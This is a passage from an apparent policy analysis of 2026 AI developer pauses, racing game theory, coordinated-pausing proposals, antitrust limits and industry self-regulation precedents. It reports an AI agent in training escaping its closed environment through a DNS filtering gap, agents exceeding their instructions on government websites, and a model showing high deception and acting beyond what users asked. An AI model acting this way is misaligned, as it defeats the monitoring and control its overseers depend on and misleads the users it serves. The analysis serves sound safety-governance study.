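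Staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, produce training data for other models and automate further engineering work. Keeping it private therefore protected the public from misuse without necessarily slowing the company down.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was holding Model 2 back. Every model is unreleased for a time, and the company may not have finished it. Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk that its models would interfere with the systems they work in, from "very low" to "low", because of that summer's incidents. Staff use creates this risk even if the model never goes on sale.

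Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models was reported on 30 November. It is too early to know how long the company will maintain it or whether its staff will keep using the models in the meantime.

### The September halt

On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman had discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. Nine days later, OpenAI paused on its own.

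The cause was a small escape by an agent in training that was supposed to look for information inside a closed environment. It tried a search tool, then tried to reach search engines directly. When that failed, it contacted a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI reported that its monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later.

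This response was much better than the one in June, when on-call staff let tests continue after a security alert. The monitoring OpenAI had added over the summer worked, but the new isolation failed, and a model again reached the internet from a place that should have had no access. OpenAI added blocks in two separate layers of its defences and later cut frontier training off from the live internet entirely.

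The halt was broader than the first. It covered training, testing and any tool use by OpenAI's newest models, but not ChatGPT or the service the company sells to software developers. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened. That run already penalised models for escaping, but the model had tried anyway, so OpenAI chose to start a new run with more alignment training. Discarding a partly trained model is a real loss, which makes it harder to dismiss as publicity than a promise to be careful.

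OpenAI announced all this on 25 September. The same day, it disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer, and Condon's report linked the halt to those incidents. OpenAI says the halt began five days before the announcement, on the day of the DNS escape. The timing matters for judging the company's motives, because it means OpenAI had stopped before the public knew about either problem.

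OpenAI said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not specify the safeguards or how confident it had to be, so outsiders could not tell on 1 October whether it had met this condition. It also expected to pause again. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported the company's view that the halt had hurt it competitively, but again gave no figure.

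### A model that failed its tests

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Gangwar writes that it was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

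Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". A new version in the same family then did badly enough in tests that the company cancelled it. Good results for one model evidently don't reliably predict results for the next, even a closely related one, and a company that skipped the tests on a minor update could have missed the problem.

This case is the best evidence that a company's private tests can stop a product. OpenAI had planned to launch the model but dropped it after the tests went badly. Still, a model that lies to its users and does things they didn't ask for is also a bad product. Business customers would have complained, so OpenAI might have cancelled it even if it cared only about sales. The public learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal before OpenAI confirmed it.

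OpenAI kept releasing models after the cancellation. Its *Safety* page lists safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra dated 26 October, and by 10 November the company was advertising GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than OpenAI had planned for a better top model.

### Did the companies choose restraint, or did pressure force it?

People who trust voluntary restraint can point to sacrifices companies have made. OpenAI delayed Astra, scrapped a training run and cancelled a finished model. Anthropic took engineers off new products. No regulator ordered any of this, and the White House was pushing against restraint. Asked about AI in late September, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

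Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August halt as a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. In her view, pacing means that developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, a two-week halt can be long enough if the repairs take two weeks.

The sceptical explanation is that the companies stopped because they had been caught. The Hugging Face break-in was public by 21 July, and both companies halted training after incidents that damaged or embarrassed them. Members of Congress were promoting a bill for an AI "kill switch". More than 1,100 employees of four developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI down if necessary. Some people in the industry saw the halts as a direct result of the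 letter.

OpenAI was also losing safety staff. Its head of safety systems, head of ethics and chief futurist all left around that time. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but he also thought more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

OpenAI's conduct before the break-in became public is the sceptics' best evidence. Its staff repeatedly saw warning signs from late May, yet the tests went on. After the public found out, the company stopped far more work, and in September it did so over a less serious escape. Publicity is the obvious explanation, but OpenAI could also have learned from the accident without any press coverage. In June the staff who had the information didn't understand what it meant, and by September everybody at OpenAI did.

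Nolan reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which could have encouraged or discouraged a pause. Investors dislike it when a company's products might break into other firms' computers, but also when its customers are leaving for a better model. A company that wanted to please investors would probably pause briefly, explain itself well and restart soon, but a company that cared only about safety might have done the same if the repairs were quick.

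OpenAI may also have paused some training to free computers for serving customers. Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra was so high in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, but it would have made the pause less of a sacrifice than it looked.

### Why a few more halts like these would not settle it

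Suppose one company halts whenever its tests reveal a serious danger, while another does so only if the public is also watching. The public has been watching constantly since July 2026, so both companies would have halted every time their tests revealed a serious danger. Ten more halts under the same conditions would still not show which policy a company follows.

The cases also aren't independent. They come from two companies in a little over two months, after the same series of accidents and during the same political argument. The largest reinforcement learning run stayed on hold partly for the same reasons as the two-week halt, so it adds almost no further evidence of restraint.

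Outsiders also see only the halts that companies disclose. Anthropic's halt became public after most of the work had resumed. People underestimate a company's caution when it quietly stops a dangerous run, and they usually don't hear about a decision to let one continue. The public knows about the warnings that OpenAI passed over in May and June only because a disaster followed and the company investigated.

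None of the halts did much harm to a company's competitive position. The longest with a known length lasted weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training at around the same time, which limited how much ground either could lose to the other. Freedman expects the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models are aligned. Neither factor has tested companies much so far, since none has had to stay paused for many months while a rival overtook it.

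Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, called the halts a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Verifiable pacing would also produce better evidence. If companies stated their conditions for stopping and restarting in advance, and let an outsider see the test results, people could check whether a company kept going when its own rules required it to stop.

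Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview from general release comes closest to distinguishing between the two explanations. It came months before the public failures of the summer, and no law required it, which counts against the claim that companies hold back only after a scandal. But Anthropic's staff and selected partners could still use the model, so the company gave up some sales and kept its technical lead.

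## How competition affects voluntary restraint

No frontier developer has yet stayed paused for months while a rival overtook it. Much of the evidence about how well restraint would survive that pressure therefore has to come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its models can show what conditions a promise needs to hold, but not whether real companies meet them.

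### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model whose safeguards need a few more months of work. Each must choose whether to wait or release early, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

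If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 1 by releasing early too and nothing by waiting. Early release is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

Frontier developers face pressure not to slow down alone, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to them in the summer of 2026, after employees of several developers signed a letter about this pressure. Anthropic cited much the same pressure as its reason for dropping its duty to pause.

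Neither company in the game has to be reckless or dishonest. Both may sincerely prefer that everyone waits, but a promise to wait doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

### What audits and penalties change

If a company also faces a penalty of 2 when it is caught releasing early, and the chance of detection is *p*, the expected penalty for early release is 2*p*.

- If B waits, A gets 4 − 2*p* by releasing early and 3 by waiting. Waiting is better when *p* is more than one half.
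- If B releases early, A gets 1 − 2*p* by doing the same and 0 by waiting. Waiting is again better when *p* is more than one half.

A company gains exactly 1 by releasing early in both cases, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1 to deter it. Any penalty above 1 is enough if auditors catch every breach, but if they catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10, more than twice the most a company can earn in this game.

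Audits and penalties therefore depend on each other. With a perfect audit but no penalty, A still gets 4 for releasing early and 3 for waiting. The White House accord, which has outside auditors but no penalties, is close to this case. A large fine does equally little if nobody can check what the company is doing. The fine must also be large relative to the gain from releasing early, and a few months' lead in this market could be worth far more than a fine that sounds enormous to the public.

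### When reputation is enough

Companies release models repeatedly, so a company that breaks a promise may be worse off later. Suppose the two companies play the original game many times, with no penalty. Each waits as long as the other does, but after a single breach, both release early in every later round.

A company that breaks the arrangement gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If it weights each round's payoff at *w* times the previous round's, its later losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*). These losses equal the gain of 1 when *w* is one third, so the company does at least as well by waiting if it gives each round at least a third of the weight of the round before.

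Most companies value next year's profits at much more than a third of this year's. But the weight a company gives to future profits also depends on whether it expects another round of competition. If it believes that whoever first automates AI research will win for good, it may give later rounds almost no weight, and then concern for its reputation won't restrain it.

Reputation is also a weaker restraint when breaches are detected slowly. If the rival needs four rounds to notice a breach, the developer that cheats gains the extra payoff of 1 four times before it loses anything, and the weight it must place on future payoffs for restraint to hold rises from 0.33 to about 0.76. Reputation should therefore restrain public releases, which everybody sees, better than training or internal deployment.

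Even when the weight is high enough for both companies to wait, they may not. If each expects the other to release early, both will. Their restraint depends on the threat that an early release by one would start a race, and carrying out that threat would endanger the public as well as the companies.

### Two models that disagree about openness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

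The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, that level is the range of possible skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With skill between 0 and 2, full enmity and five teams, each team chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

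The table applies the model's formulas to this range of skill. At a range of 2, the largest possible difference in skill matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

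More teams usually make the race to develop AI more dangerous, and so does more enmity between them. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety work to stay ahead.

This seems to be a reason not to publish what unreleased AI models can do. But the modeled teams choose only once and can't respond to each other, so there is no cooperation between them that openness could protect.

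*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and pacing means staying level with it. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

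The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. The result changes at two cutoffs for the rate of disaster, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

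- Below 0.5, firms that start level with safety research can't sustain pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, firms may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, pacing can last but constant racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

Profit-seeking firms can restrain each other without a government if they have enough to lose. If they have somewhat less to lose, a public statement might help even without a penalty, by persuading each firm that the other will slow down. But if safety research is already far behind, the leading firm races anyway.

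In this model, openness makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for a year before deployment. If safety research slows firms to half of top speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed can build a lead worth six months of work at that speed before its rival reacts. Cheating becomes more attractive the longer it can stay hidden, so Fudenberg and Koh see value in evaluators who work inside a company and can report its progress early. OpenAI's embedded assessments could serve this purpose if the evaluators are allowed to see unreleased models and tell rivals what they find.

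The hopeful result also requires both firms to recognise the danger. A firm that wrongly thinks the risk is low will race. The model's cutoffs also cannot be applied if nobody can measure the real risk.

### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve in a three-company race. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI development and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable.

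| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows drastically, the others respond | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three equally | 69 months | 6% |

When the third company slows down, its two rivals also slow down, but they only reduce the share of their computing they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. One company's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of what the common rule would.

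Gan set the model up to reproduce the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not forecasts. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the contest for market leadership accounts for much less of the difference.

Gan also applied the model to the White House accord, which includes audits but no speed limit. If audits got every company to raise the share of its computing used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would respond by racing faster. Combining the same increase in safety research with a common speed limit would lower the risk to 4%.

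### Customers, laggards and foreign rivals

Customers may reward safety. If they pay a company a bonus of more than 1 for waiting, waiting becomes its best choice in the two-company game, even without a penalty. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has tried to create such a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

Competition most encourages the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as a model's honesty. Customers have less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Amodei concluded in September that careful development was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly.

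Companies also differ in how much they gain by releasing first. Suppose releasing first is worth 6 instead of 4 to a company that is losing customers. If the penalty is 2, the company still gets 4 even when it is certain to be caught, which is more than the 3 it gets by waiting. A penalty that restrains the leader may therefore be too small to restrain a company in third place.

Experiments with people support this concern. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game in which a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. A company three steps behind a leader that plays safe can catch up in six rounds of unsafe moves, but it risks losing everything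 it has earned. Company boards may behave differently from volunteers in a simple game, but it is plausible that both are tempted to gamble when they are losing.

The leading developer may be tempted to support a slowdown because it could preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for one while Anthropic was winning the race. This gives rivals a reason to distrust any plan that Anthropic designs, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

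Foreign rivals may stay out of a deal, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counters that Chinese companies partly depend on American work. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from through distillation and less advanced methods to steal. This would slow only the part of Chinese progress that relies on copying, so the argument supports a moderate slowdown better than a long halt.

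### The coordinated pausing scheme

A company may be willing to stop only if its competitors do. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Without a way to arrange a joint pause, even a popular appeal can fail. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training for six months, and none did.

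Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a procedure with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use, and holds back related research papers.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator alerts the other developers, who pause their own similar models.
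4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and builds better safeguards. An outside body should probably oversee this work.
5. Developers resume when the models meet a safety standard, which may be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

The third step separates this scheme from an ordinary safety framework. If the scheme had been in force in August 2026 and had treated OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability as a failed test, other companies with similar models would have had to stop as well. Stopping would then have put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage, which would have made it easier for the company to admit the danger.

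Alaga and Schuett leave important details open, including how dangerous a model must be to fail and which other models count as similar. Companies could train their models to pass the tests. A leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a trailing one could do so to catch up. Developers might also keep improving their methods during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ends.

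Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that fears of China catching up were overblown because pauses would be short, US export controls limited China's supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. The last reason is out of date, since Chinese developers now publish some of the strongest models that anyone can download.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, each sign up with the same auditor, or obey a law. The paper presents the shared auditor as the best compromise for now and recommends a legal duty eventually. Under a contract, a company can still gain by breaking the agreement if the fine is smaller than the gain, as the two-company game predicts.

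### Why a pause might break competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they automatically treat some kinds as illegal, including deals between competitors to limit output. A joint pause by AI developers is, in form, a deal between competitors to stop developing and selling products.

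Felstead compares the legal risk of the four versions:

| Version | Who checks | Legal risk for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | The public and whistleblowers | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a joint contract | The companies themselves | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
| Each company signs with a shared auditor | The auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
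| A law requires the pause | A regulator | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Features such as firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, checks on compliance and consequences for cheating make a pause credible, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists. A voluntary pause without them is therefore the safest legally, but also the most likely to fail because of the prisoner's dilemma.

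Arguing that an agreement to pause protects the public might not help companies defend it against an antitrust claim. When American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety, the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product, but a company that relied on that distinction would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

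On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement mostly formed on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

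Public support for an idea is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, and the case appears undecided. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. OpenAI's halt two days later was that kind of decision.

Company leaders disagree about how serious the legal obstacle is. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Legal uncertainty can stop cooperation even if the companies would win in court. An article in Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, even about security.

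The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them to explicitly protect work on AI safety and security in the guidance. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. But sharing a warning is much easier to protect legally than agreeing to stop work. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was open to "creative solutions" for AI but intended to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

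Officials have reason to be careful, because companies could use a broad safety exemption to delay products, protect their profits or shut out smaller rivals. European law has a similar ban but allows exemptions, as *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) describes, so a worldwide agreement would have to satisfy more than one set of rules.

### The state lawmakers' pacing proposal

On 3 September 2026, five state lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for the framework to be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties".

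The lawmakers wanted the companies to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable models. They presented the framework as an addition to state, federal and international action, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

Unlike the White House accord, the proposal covers speed. Outside verification would also make breaches more likely to be detected. But the one-page proposal doesn't specify how fast companies may go, what should trigger a slowdown, who decides when it ends or what happens to a company that cheats. Without a penalty, it would have to rely on reputation and each company's fear of restarting the race.

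The competition-law problem is also clearest when companies negotiate jointly, and a request from state lawmakers doesn't protect them from federal law. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. A legal speed limit would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary framework, and those that complied would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with their rivals.

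## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Game theory predicts that companies will break a promise when they benefit from doing so and nobody checks or punishes them. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have each regulated themselves for decades under very different arrangements, so their records partly test that prediction.

### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

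Responsible Care set out more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets for reducing pollution. Companies assessed their own progress and did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member company but had not done so in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced pollution faster than non-members. They used official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

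The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. But that stricter test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed an effect. They found no sign in either analysis that membership helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that had little to do with the programme.

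King and Lenox suspect that membership acted as a "smoke screen". A careless company could join, look as responsible as everyone else, and face less pressure to improve.

Later research found a similar effect on pollution but a better one on accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same economists, estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A second method also found a reduction, but one less than a quarter as large. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls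 on its neighbours.

From 2005 the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

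The design of the audits could explain these results. According to an early conference paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), the auditors check that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but they don't require any particular level of emissions. Auditors under the White House accord could do something similar, because their job is to assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

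The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still reports improvements by its members. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the programme.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a model for the oil industry and described INPO's inspections in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report.

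About 20 people inspect each site every two years. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. A third of the inspectors are on loan from other utilities for that one inspection.

INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and tells them every site's grade. The chief executive responsible for a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though by 2011 no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

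Poor grades also cost members money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways it holds members to account, and a 2011 presentation published by CSIS, a think tank, links a plant's rating to its insurance.

INPO has no legal power over its members, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses, inspects and fines them. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in an ordered shutdown.

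The public sees little of INPO's oversight because its reports are confidential. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC still did its own inspections. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Confidentiality may make operators more candid, but people living near a plant might never hear about the problem.

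INPO's success is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure. Every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison, and the NRC supervised the same plants throughout. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The finding is encouraging, but it comes from a model of what INPO contributed.

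INPO now has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Of the others, Oklo hoped to join, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully. The NRC was planning fewer plant inspections, arguing partly that the industry already had a strong safety culture. That argument is weaker for companies that have never run a reactor and haven't joined INPO, which maintains that culture.

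### Stockbrokers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that supervises US brokerage firms. According to FINRA's *2025 Industry Snapshot*, members' fees pay for its work, and its board includes both industry and public governors. But federal law gives FINRA its responsibilities, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

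FINRA enforces federal securities law as well as its own rules, and it can fine or expel a member. Expulsion is a serious threat because a firm generally must be a member to deal with the public. A broker therefore can't escape the rules by leaving FINRA, the way a chemical company could by leaving Responsible Care.

FINRA does use these powers. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports a law firm's count of 431 disciplinary actions and $75 million in fines in 2025, although one firm paid $26 million of that. The number of actions fell 22% from the previous year. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may be looking less hard. The count doesn't show which, or how much fraud FINRA prevents.

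A voluntary scheme in the same industry failed. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks opt into a programme under which they assessed their own risks. *Changing Business as Usual* recounts that the SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the risk of falling house prices. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an AI standards body modelled on a financial regulator, but unless a law backed it, the body would be more like the SEC's programme than like FINRA.

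### RAND's study of security rules

Protecting model weights is closer to guarding dangerous materials or secret files than to supervising brokers. In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, though few worked at AI developers at the time.

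They concluded that such a system needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. When any of these was weak, more companies left gaps in their security.

Self-reporting was a common weakness. US health officials at first relied mainly on care providers' own assessments, then audited a sample and found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found security gaps, including logins that needed only a password. Outside checks can fail too. Some scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

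Electric utilities set up voluntary reliability standards after a huge blackout in 1965, but the industry body that ran them lacked legal authority, and some utilities did not fully follow them. The body itself asked for legal powers, and Congress provided them in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

Mitch and colleagues describe four options for AI developers and rate them as follows:

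| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
| Government buys only from developers that meet its standards | Medium | Medium | Moderate |
| An industry body certifies developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government advice and intelligence | Low | Low | Light |

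Under the strictest option, a new institute in the Commerce Department could inspect developers, have government teams try to break into their systems, and suspend their operations. The industry body could publicly withdraw a company's certificate, but companies could decline to join it.

RAND advises choosing among the options based on how dangerous frontier AI is and whether companies already have enough reason to protect it. It thinks government rules, the strictest option, may be justified if the harm could be catastrophic. The leading developers' own safety frameworks cover catastrophic harm, so their account of the danger supports government rules.

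The ratings are judgements, because there is too little public data on companies' security under each set of rules for RAND to say which works best.

### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

Five conditions recur in the more successful cases, although FINRA manages without the first.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA | Frontier developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | About 160 firms in 1996 | 26 utilities in 2011 | No, thousands of firms | Yes, six signed the White House accord |
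| Shared interest in no one failing | Mainly to protect the industry's reputation | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Inspection | By outsiders only from 2005, and of management systems | Every two years, with staff from other utilities | Yes | Companies must engage auditors by 31 December |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Poor grades, higher insurance costs, shutdown | Fines and expulsion | None in the accord |
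| Credible legal threat | Not tied to the programme | The NRC | Federal law and the SEC | Some laws, but no dedicated federal regulator |

Six companies are few enough to negotiate with each other and notice which developers haven't joined. But the most careless developer may be one of those outside the group, as the new reactor companies are outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

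AI developers have less of a shared interest in each other's safety than nuclear operators do. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to abandon nuclear energy, so every operator has reason to worry about the least safe one. Regulation also limited competition between US utilities, so they had little to gain from a rival's trouble. An AI developer's customers, however, can switch to a competitor within a day. A catastrophe would probably bring strict rules for all developers, but a smaller failure at one company may help the others.

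Even a real shared interest can lead companies to protect their reputations rather than reduce harm. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry, and that this harm shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Taken with the pollution studies, this suggests that Responsible Care did more for its members' reputations than for the environment. AI companies could likewise form a body that reassures the public without making models much safer.

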